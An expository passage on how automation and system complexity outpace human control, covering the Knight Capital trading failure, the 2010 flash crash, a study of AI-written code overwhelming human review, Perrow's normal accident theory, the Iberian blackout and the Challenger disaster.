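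Nobody could have approved 1,500 trades a second one by one. But Knight's staff had 45 minutes to disconnect the router, and almost an hour and a half before that to act on the e-mails. They noticed early that something was wrong, and disconnecting a router probably doesn't take long. Most of the delay seems to have come from deciding what to do, since the technicians tried to repair the router while it was still running. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The router also had no automatic stop, although Knight had one for some strategies of one of its trading groups.

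Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying these findings. The SEC (2013) called it the agency's first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market. Because the case concerned that rule, the order covers missing controls in much more detail than what the staff knew and considered during the 45 minutes. It is good evidence that cheap precautions were missing, but weaker evidence that the staff would have stopped the router in time with better warnings.

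### The crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's trouble came from a fault inside one firm, but in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, programs belonging to many firms reacted to one another, and US share prices plunged and recovered in a little over half an hour. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their joint reconstruction, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), on 30 September, almost five months later. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every regular daytime trade from the start of that week in May through the day of the crash, in the market where the staffs believed it began.

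Traders in that market buy and sell the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors use it to bet on the stock market or protect themselves against a fall. One contract was worth about $50,000 at the time.

The market was already nervous about the debt crisis in Greece. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern Time a mutual fund company, which Mother Jones (2010) identified as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas, began to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect its shareholdings. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* pointed out that the company could have sold them in one block or put a person in charge of the sale. Instead it used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

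High-frequency traders, whose programs may buy and sell many times a second, bought some of these contracts but quickly sold them on, often to each other. According to the staff report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over 33 per cent of the total volume. Yet they typically held no more than three or four thousand between them.

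The selling program counted all this reselling as volume. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, for example, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, even though nobody new wants to own them. Heavy trading is normally a sign that a seller will find buyers easily, but it wasn't that afternoon.

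By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. A safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, but many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal.

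The fund company had 13 minutes to stop the program, so speed alone does not explain why the selling continued. Someone had also decided, before the sale began, that the program should ignore the price. Other traders were in a much worse position, because to respond sensibly they would have had to work out within minutes what the regulators' staffs needed months to establish.

### Seller, fast traders or manipulator?

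The staff report treated the large sale as the trigger, though the two commissions took no position on their staffs' findings. Nanex, a market data company, objected that the seller never placed orders that would execute immediately, so it could not have forced prices down as the report described. But a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available.

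Kirilenko and colleagues studied the high-frequency traders, whom many people suspected of causing the crash. They identified the 16 accounts that traded most often without building up large holdings, and compared their behaviour during the crash with the three days before it. The relationship between these accounts' trading and price movements hardly changed while prices fell. Together, the accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, whereas in the minutes before the low, long-term sellers sold roughly 30,000 more than long-term buyers bought. The fast traders would not have absorbed a sale of that size on any day.

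Fast traders may still have made the crash worse even if their trading pattern didn't change. A habit of selling quickly may be harmless when there are plenty of buyers but deepen a fall when there are few. Just before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively while the price dropped further. In an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that such traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by taking the available bids and offers ahead of everyone else. In the published version, they do not claim to show causes, since traders react to prices as well as affect them.

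A third explanation emerged in 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his family's home in London, with contributing to the crash through "spoofing". A spoofer places large orders, intending to cancel them before they trade, to mislead others about supply and demand. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea doesn't show how far prices would have fallen without his deceptive orders. Kirilenko and colleagues' data can't show this either, because they include completed trades but not cancelled orders.

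The three explanations are compatible. Spoofing could have discouraged buyers before the large sale began, and fast reselling could have accelerated the sale once it started. The sale is a good candidate for the trigger because its size and timing are well documented. How much each factor contributed is much less certain, since nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of them.

### What a trading halt gives back

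The five-second pause was itself automatic. Many investors leave "stop" orders to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. The exchange's software pauses trading if a chain of these sales would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, roughly half a per cent at the time. During the pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets the price at which trading resumes.

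CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause had let buyers come back and led to the recovery. It urged regulators to require similar mechanisms elsewhere. CME was praising its own product, but the timing supports its claim, because the price steadied as soon as trading resumed. One event can't prove that the price would have kept falling without the pause, but it probably would have, because so few buy orders were left.

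A trading halt helps to meet the speed condition by delaying trades that would cause harm. Five seconds is long enough for programs to place new orders, and perhaps for a trader who has already decided to buy, but it is too short for a person to find out why a market is collapsing. People need a halt of minutes at least to investigate and consult others.

Even the shortest pause gives people some control, because they choose beforehand when it will happen. Nobody at the exchange had to make a decision at 2:45:28 because somebody had already decided how large a price movement was too large. The signallers in the railway experiment did something similar when they used reminders to limit what their software could do. With a halt, more automation gives people more control, but it also makes them depend on another machine, whose settings may be wrong for the next crisis.

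Halts can also move the problem elsewhere. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several shares that afternoon, but according to CME Group, orders for them went to other trading venues that may have had fewer buyers. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many trading firms also had their own automatic safety limits, which paused their programs when buyers were already scarce. The limits were sensible for each firm, but they left the market as a whole with even fewer buy orders.

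Halting a process helps only if it is safe to stop. A broker that disconnects its router loses some business, but a pilot cannot pause an aircraft in a stall.

### A company that doubled its output of code

When a system produces more than people can check, halting it does not solve the problem, because the unchecked items are still there when it restarts. Software companies now face this problem because artificial intelligence (AI) can write code much faster than people can read it. Programmers normally submit a change as a "pull request", which colleagues review before anyone merges it into the main program.

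*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a medium-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They roughly managed it in ten months. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. AI may not explain all of the increase, because developers chose when and how much to use it. The paper's main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

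The total number of pull requests grew even more, and the number of reviewers did not keep pace.

| | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that drew a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
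| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, about 11 received no human review. Later there were about 310 for every original 100, and about 99 of them received no human review, a ninefold increase. The number with written comments rose from 39 to about 65, only slightly more than expected from the growth in reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the mandate, but approved roughly twice as many without writing anything.

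So the volume condition applied to the company. Reviewers had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading, and the extra work mostly went to AI tools or was approved without comment. Waiting times fit this account. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. Waiting times across all pull requests fell sooner because more of them skipped careful human review.

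Other developers describe the same pressure. In the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 per cent of 239 respondents said that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones had become common in their projects, and 57.7 per cent called the increase moderate or significant. These figures are based on respondents' impressions rather than counts of pull requests, but they suggest that the problem extends beyond one company with an ambitious target.

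He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only a little, and the share that undid an earlier change went down slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If lenient review had let through a lot of obviously broken code, at least one of these measures should have changed noticeably.

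The merge rate is a poor measure of review, however, because it would be close to 100 per cent if reviewers approved everything without reading it. The revert rate can also miss defects, since somebody has to notice a defect and decide to remove the change, which is less likely when fewer people read the code. Developers may also repair a bad change instead of reverting it. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer's reverts had grown by a factor of 1.4 and all pull requests by 1.8, so reverts fell as a share of pull requests even though their number rose.

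The flat figures fit several explanations. The AI reviewers may catch as many faults as people did, or much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary. Faults may also be building up that will show only when someone changes the code or when it fails in use. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, service failures and how hard the code is to maintain. Review also teaches developers how their colleagues' code works, and neither merge rates nor reverts would show whether developers were learning less.

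A company could narrow down these explanations by giving experienced reviewers enough time to check a random sample of the changes that no person had read. This would take far less work than reviewing everything and would show how many faults the AI reviewers miss. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and track the code that nobody reads.

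## Accidents from interactions nobody foresaw

Most of the trading programs in the crash of May 2010 did what their owners had set them to do, and the damage came from how they affected one another. The American sociologist Charles Perrow had already set out a general theory of such events in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that certain technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are, and that extra warnings and safeguards may create new kinds of accident because each one makes the system more complicated. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's own structure, even if they happen only once in a century.

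### Complexity and coupling

In *Accidents, Normal*, a 2001 encyclopedia article, Perrow describes two properties that make systems prone to such accidents. One is interactive complexity, the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. An assembly line has little of it. If a machine in the middle breaks, the stations after it run out of work, and everyone can see why. A chemical plant has more, because it may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one place can show up as a strange temperature somewhere else. Instruments that measure a process only indirectly make it even harder for operators to see what is happening.

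Parts of a system are tightly coupled when they are linked so directly that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. The system's steps must follow in a fixed order without delay, and the only substitutes are those the designers provided. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision next term. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. Nobody can stop the water when it gives way, but it is easy to understand what happened.

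Perrow's chart combines the two properties. These are some of the systems he placed in it.

| | Mostly linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

Perrow expects normal accidents, which he also calls "system accidents", in the top right-hand cell. Two or more failures, which may be small, combine in a way that the designers didn't anticipate and the operators weren't trained for. The operators can't understand what is happening because the system is so complex, and tight coupling leaves them no time to find out.

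Planners have trouble anticipating every interaction because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. A system of *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 parts have 45 pairs and 100 parts have 4,950, or 110 times as many. Failures can also involve three or four parts at once, and 100 parts form about 3.9 million different sets of four.

Suppose that each of the 100 parts is out of order 1 per cent of the time, independently. The chance that four particular parts are out of order together is one in 100 million, and a designer might reasonably ignore it. But the chance that any four or more parts are out of order together is about 1.8 per cent. Most of these combinations do no harm, because most parts of a real plant barely affect each other. Perrow's claim holds if even a few dangerous combinations remain unidentified and the plant runs long enough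 for one of them to occur.

This is a good argument that designers will miss something, but a weaker one about how much danger follows, because it gives no accident rate. A plant that is bound to have a system accident once in 10,000 years may be safer than a simple one that breaks every decade. Perrow also grants that a serious accident becomes a catastrophe only with further bad luck. The 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England happened on a Saturday, when few workers were there and many of the townspeople were out shopping. Perrow would abandon or drastically redesign only systems that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas.

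The two properties also require conflicting kinds of control. A tightly coupled system needs central command, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system. But a complex system needs local discretion, because only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow thought it difficult and perhaps impossible for one organisation to do both. He found that risky organisations usually leaned towards central command because designers and managers prefer it, and he saw no clear solution except a redesign that would make the system less efficient.

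### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny investigated the accident and reported that October.

At about four in the morning, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The steam generators remove heat from the water that cools the reactor, so this cooling water grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let some of it out, and within seconds the reactor shut itself down, both as designed. But nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown. Backup pumps started, but closed valves kept their water from reaching the steam generators. Somebody had probably left them closed after a test two days earlier. The control panel had a light for each valve, but a maintenance tag hid one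 of the lights, and the operators took about eight minutes to find the problem.

Meanwhile the relief valve, which should have closed after 13 seconds, stuck open, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. A light on the panel indicated that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The company had added this light after the valve stuck open a year earlier. Over 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones.

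Emergency pumps came on automatically after about two minutes and forced fresh water into the reactor. The operators then cut this flow back sharply because the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. They had been trained never to let that tank fill up, and a high level normally meant that the reactor had plenty of water. This time, steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into the tank while the reactor was running short. The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, until someone who had just arrived suspected a leak and the crew closed a second valve behind it. Over half of the core melted. The building held in nearly all the radioactive material, and the commission expected the effects on physical health to be negligible.

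Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Any of them alone would have been easy to handle. He also stresses that the operators made things worse by following their training.

The Kemeny commission was harder on the operators. It found that their inappropriate action was the main factor in turning a minor incident into a serious accident, since the core would have survived if they had left the emergency pumps alone. But it attributed their actions to their training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. It held the company, its suppliers and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, responsible for these problems. It thought the regulator had focused on equipment and neglected the people who ran it, and had worried more about large, sudden breaks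 than slow leaks. Given so many deficiencies, the commission was convinced that "an accident like Three Mile Island was eventually inevitable".

The commission thought the accident was inevitable as long as the deficiencies remained, and it recommended ways to remove them. Perrow also thought an accident was inevitable, but he believed that even a company that tried very hard to prevent one would eventually have one.

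The record supports the commission on this point. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had made both reactors, understood what had happened and urged the firm to give operators clear instructions. Those instructions had still not reached Three Mile Island when the accident happened there 13 months after his warning. At least one person had therefore foreseen the dangerous combination, but the organisations failed to pass on what he knew.

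The accident does not fit Perrow's own definition very well either. In *Normal Accidents*, a later essay in The Montreal Review, he reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe", but he also writes that people at all levels of the company at Three Mile Island did not seem to have tried very hard. He took from the accident the more worrying thought that trying harder might not have been enough, which may be true but cannot be proved by this accident.

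### The blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply at 12:33 on the afternoon of 28 April 2025. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts (MW) and took 16 hours to restore supply, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, led by two experts from Austria and Hungary. The panel included members from grid operators and regulators, including those of Spain and Portugal, but none from the generating companies. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the blackout as the worst in Europe for over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

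Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. A long-distance line supplies reactive power when lightly loaded, so the voltage tends to rise when less power flows.

Voltage had been varying noticeably since 10:30 that morning. Before the blackout, the grid also had several oscillations, in which power and voltage swing back and forth over long distances. The Spanish and French operators damped them with an agreed procedure. This left some lines carrying less power, and the voltage rose but stayed within the permitted range.

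Spain's operators control steady changes in voltage mainly with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and had to reconnect them by hand. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' total capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to connect the rest.

The power stations did little to control the voltage. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so a plant that absorbed 10 units at full output would absorb only 5 at half output, even when the voltage was rising and the grid needed it to absorb more. Conventional power stations were supposed to adjust to the grid's needs at least 75 per cent of the time. Some fell short but paid no penalty, and the rules did not say how they should respond to rapid changes.

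The collapse itself took less than half a minute.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

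The three losses of generation totalled 2,010 MW, less than 8 per cent of what Spain was using, but a feedback loop magnified the damage. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect the machinery. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage up further and made other generators disconnect. Spain allows up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which generators disconnect. Many plants also had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

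The last automatic defence was designed for falling frequency. It cuts off some customers so that demand matches the remaining supply. It did so in both countries but could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage, and it also disconnected equipment that had been absorbing reactive power.

Plants disconnected automatically and quickly, while Spanish operators switched the coils by hand. Each plant's protection made sense for its owner, much as the trading firms' safety limits did in 2010, but together these protections deprived the grid of voltage control when it was most needed. More automation in the right place, such as generators that respond to voltage automatically, would have given operators more control.

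The panel concluded that there was no single root cause. Damian Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, told reporters that "it was a perfect storm of multiple factors", according to Euronews (2026). The panel did not claim that bad luck was to blame or that every factor mattered equally. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that the "key phenomenon" was ineffective voltage control in Spain, a weakness to which several parties had contributed. The panel also tested a popular explanation, that the grid had too little inertia, meaning too few heavy spinning generators that resist changes in frequency. It found that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronisation with the rest of the European grid even with significantly more inertia. The panel left questions of liability to national authorities.

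The blackout shows both of Perrow's properties. A fix for one problem made another worse, and the second and third groups of generators disconnected within about a second of each other. But it is a poor example of an unavoidable accident, because some generators had not followed the rules and the panel considered its remedies already technically feasible.

### Are the categories clear enough to test?

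The blackout is also a problem for Perrow's chart, which places power grids on the linear side, where he does not expect system accidents. Grids may have become more complex since 1984, as thousands of small producers have joined them, or the chart may have been wrong. It is hard to tell which without a way to measure complexity.

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins pressed this objection in 1999, in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory*. He argued that Perrow had not defined complexity or coupling well enough for two people to classify a system the same way, and that the theory covers only a very small share of accidents. In 2001 he added that even Three Mile Island looked like an ordinary management failure in which warnings had been neglected.

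Whether an accident came from a failed part or a bad interaction can depend on what counts as a part. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a note from the research group RVS, points out that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part. The misleading light at Three Mile Island would then be another faulty component, and the accident would look less like a strange interaction.

Perrow acknowledged substantial limits to the scope of his theory. He wrote that none of the famous disasters soon after his book, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, was a system accident, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes in all of them. He was also struck by how little happened on 1 January 2000, when many computers could not handle the new date. Many failures occurred, but they stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. In 1999,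 Wolf and Berniker found ways to measure complexity and coupling in chemical plants, and Perrow said their findings supported the theory. Their work is a start, but it doesn't show that the same measures would work for a power grid or a hospital.

### Organisations with few accidents

Perrow complained that investigators look at the plant that had an accident and ignore plants with the same conditions that had none. Other researchers, including Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini and Karlene Roberts, did study organisations that avoid accidents. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams, and called the successful ones high-reliability organisations. Roberts counted an organisation as high-reliability if it could have failed with catastrophic results tens of thousands of times but did not.

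These researchers attributed the success to leaders who put safety and performance first, constant learning from small incidents, and plenty of backups for equipment and people. They also thought good organisations escape Perrow's dilemma. An aircraft carrier has a strict chain of command, yet the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can call off a landing. Training gives everyone the same understanding of a crisis, so people can act on their own and still work together.

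Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that most of this is irrelevant because the organisations studied were neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. Perrow says much the same. The sailor can stop a landing but not order one. And the carriers were operating in peacetime, when a captain can cancel flying in bad weather with little consequence.

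They also object to Roberts's test. Almost any hazardous activity could fail at every moment, so even an organisation with daily accidents might pass. A proper comparison needs accident rates, and by that measure carrier landings are fairly dangerous. These criticisms are convincing for carriers and air traffic control. But the people who ran air traffic control managed to loosen its coupling, which counts against the idea that a risky system must stay risky.

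The value of backups is disputed. If a pump fails on one occasion in 100, two independent pumps will both fail on one occasion in 10,000. But if a shared cause, such as a careless mechanic, also disables both on one occasion in 1,000, the pair will fail about 11 times as often. Dulac and colleagues mention an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines after mechanics left the sealing rings off the oil plugs in each one. A safety device can also cause an accident. In 1966, a piece of zirconium fitted as a precaution in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

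In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied both theories to the American nuclear arsenal. It was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the arsenal had never had an accidental nuclear explosion and seemed very reliable. Sagan found a long record of accidents and near misses. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm to launch instead, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

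Sagan judged that Perrow's theory explained this record better than its rival. According to Perrow, Sagan also strengthened the theory by adding two reasons why organisations fail to learn: people have limited time and understanding, and groups protect their own interests. As a result, training was often ineffective, and staff drew the wrong lessons from accidents or none at all.

A defender of high reliability could fairly answer that a near miss is also a success, since the officer did reach the runway. But a near miss is more reassuring when a planned safeguard prevented the accident than when a lucky improvisation did. The car on the runway looks like improvisation, which a safe system should not have to rely on.

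### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the three critics above, thinks that both camps confuse safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its parts met their specifications. Its legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded during the descent. The programmers had written the software to treat such a signal as a touchdown, so it switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Better legs or a second copy of the software would not have prevented the crash.

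Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of control. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), an analyst starts with constraints, such as the rule that the engines must run until the lander reaches the ground, and then identifies who or what enforces each one, from the software up through managers and regulators to the legislature. Every controller needs an accurate picture of what it controls and feedback to keep that picture up to date. An accident happens when these controls fail to keep the system within its constraints, whether or not a part has broken.

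Contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The government had earlier closed its water-testing laboratory, and the private laboratories that replaced it had no duty to report contamination to the ministries. Officials still had the authority to act but no longer received the information they needed, so the control loop broke at the sensing step. Leveson adds that such arrangements tend to decay under pressure to save money, a form of drift.

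On this view, Perrow was too pessimistic because he mainly considered one way to make a system safer, adding backups. Dulac and colleagues list others that often make a system simpler, such as replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, or fitting interlocks like those that keep railway signallers from setting conflicting routes. Designers can also prepare for an accident without foreseeing its cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

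The counting argument supports them. Suppose an engineer divides 100 parts into ten groups of ten, and the groups can affect each other only through one controlled connection between each pair of groups. Each group has 45 pairs of parts, which makes 450 pairs in all, and there are 45 connections between groups. The total is 495 possible interactions to check, a tenth of the original 4,950.

Leveson's approach has a weakness similar to the one Hopkins found in Perrow's. After any accident, an investigator can name a constraint that somebody failed to enforce, so the claim that control was inadequate can never be proved false. The model is more useful before an accident, when engineers can use it to ask what each controller knows and can do. Applied to the Spanish grid, it would have raised questions about coils that people switched by hand and power stations that faced no financial penalty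 for ignoring voltage. It is unclear whether engineers would have asked those questions in time. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* illustrates the method mainly with accidents that had already happened.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Perrow also wanted simpler and more loosely coupled designs. He accepted that engineers might in time make nuclear plants highly reliable, but he doubted that the people in charge would pay for it. His example is the Canadian reactor design, reportedly safer and more forgiving than the American one but much less efficient. The crew on duty may therefore be unable to prevent an accident that the people who chose the design could have avoided.

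## How small decisions add up to a change nobody decided

A safe design can also become dangerous if the people who run the system gradually change how they work. Safety researchers call it drift when an organisation moves towards danger through steps that each seem reasonable. Automation can spread in the same way. A company that removes one job or one check at a time can end up depending on machines to a degree that nobody there chose.

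### Pressure towards a boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen pictured the possible ways of doing a job as an area with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, the staff have more work than they can manage beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers avoid bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff avoid overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both tend to bring the work closer to the safety boundary.

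Work can move toward that boundary without anyone aiming for it. People vary how they work from day to day because no set of instructions covers every situation. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. But variations that save money or effort are more likely to become habits, so on average the work moves in one direction.

Managers can see bankruptcy coming in the accounts, and staff soon notice when they are overworked. The safety boundary is harder to see, because a hazardous plant usually has several defences and losing one has no immediate effect. Suppose the staff of a chemical works make ten serious errors a year, and each of three independent checks misses one error in ten. One error in 1,000 gets past all three, causing an accident about once a century on average. If a manager drops one check to save money, one error in 100 gets through, and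 the average rises to one accident every ten years.

The danger is now ten times greater, but the manager probably won't notice. The chance of five years without an accident was about 95 per cent with three checks and is still about 61 per cent with two. After five good years, the manager may well conclude that the check was unnecessary and drop another, which would lead to about one accident a year.

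Staff also cannot judge their own margin of safety without knowing what other departments have done. Rasmussen's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. A shipyard had added heavy equipment to the ship. Trucks came aboard overloaded, and the ferry took too many passengers. Managers had moved it to a port where the berth required a different docking procedure, and they pressed the crew to save time. Each decision-maker was trying to run one part of the business efficiently, and none of them could easily see the combined effect of their decisions.

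Rasmussen concluded that preventing the final error in such a case only postpones the accident, because another error will set it off later. This is plausible when several defences are already gone. But he drew his evidence from inquiries into disasters, including Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Chernobyl, so it omits companies that faced the same pressure and had no accident, which is the gap Perrow complained of. His model therefore explains well how drift can happen, but it does not show how often drift ends in an accident.

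### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. NASA engineers had found hot-gas damage to these seals after earlier flights, but each time a second O-ring had kept the gas in. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived its requirements for the seals instead of stopping the flights to redesign the joint.

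In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers who approved the launch had made a disastrous mistake but were not guilty of misconduct. She found that NASA engineers had repeatedly seen signs of danger, officially acknowledged them, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk before the shuttle flew. In each review, they compared the new damage with what previous reviews had accepted, so the standard became looser although nobody had proposed to loosen it.

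Small allowances can add up quickly. Suppose a company accepts any wear that is at most 20 per cent worse than the worst it has accepted before. After five such decisions, it could be accepting wear about 2.5 times the original limit (1.2⁵), and after ten, about six times. If it had compared each case with the original limit, it would have rejected the first one that exceeded it.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan also explains why the damage did not alarm the engineers. After a flight with damaged seals, the next flight often had less damage or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Some damage fell outside the accepted range, but in circumstances so unusual that engineers did not expect it to recur. Eventually damage became so frequent that they took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

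NASA also had a schedule to keep, and it depended on Congress for money every year. It stopped flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to thoroughly study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

Before every launch, NASA held a four-tier review that was open to everyone and deliberately adversarial. But the senior participants relied on project engineers for information, so each tier passed on the same analysis. An error in that analysis could get past all four tiers, just as one careless mechanic can disable both a pump and its backup.

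### The problem of hindsight

One objection is that drift is visible only in hindsight. Organisations change constantly, and most changes do no harm. After an accident, an investigator can pick out the changes that led to it and present them as a steady drift towards it. If the shuttle had flown another hundred missions safely, the same decisions might now look like sound engineering judgement. Vaughan accepts part of this objection, stressing that the signs of danger looked much clearer after the accident than before it.

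The objection is a good reason not to blame people for missing a pattern. But it does not show that the danger was impossible to find in time, because NASA's flight records contained strong evidence of it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found heat damage to seals on all four flights with a joint temperature of 17°C (63°F) or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights.

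Suppose temperature made no difference, so that the seven flights with damage were a random selection from the 24. There are 10,626 ways to choose four flights out of 24, and only 35 of them use just the seven flights with damage. The chance that the four coldest flights would all have damage is therefore about one in 300. This overstates the evidence a little, because the commission could choose where to draw the line between cold and warm after seeing the data. But a simple graph of all the flights would have given people reason to ask whether temperature mattered, and the Challenger launched on a much colder morning than any earlier flight. Some engineers did warn about the cold beforehand, but according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they did not have enough data to persuade the managers.

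NASA's record of safe flights was much weaker evidence. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, but even with a one in 25 risk of disaster on each flight, there would have been a 38 per cent chance of such a record (0.96²⁴).

Organisations can therefore look for drift without waiting for an accident. They can count the current exceptions to a rule, record when somebody last tested each defence, and compare the condition of equipment with the original standard instead of with its condition last year. None of these measures predicts when an accident will happen, but managers can use them to set a limit before they are under pressure to ignore it.

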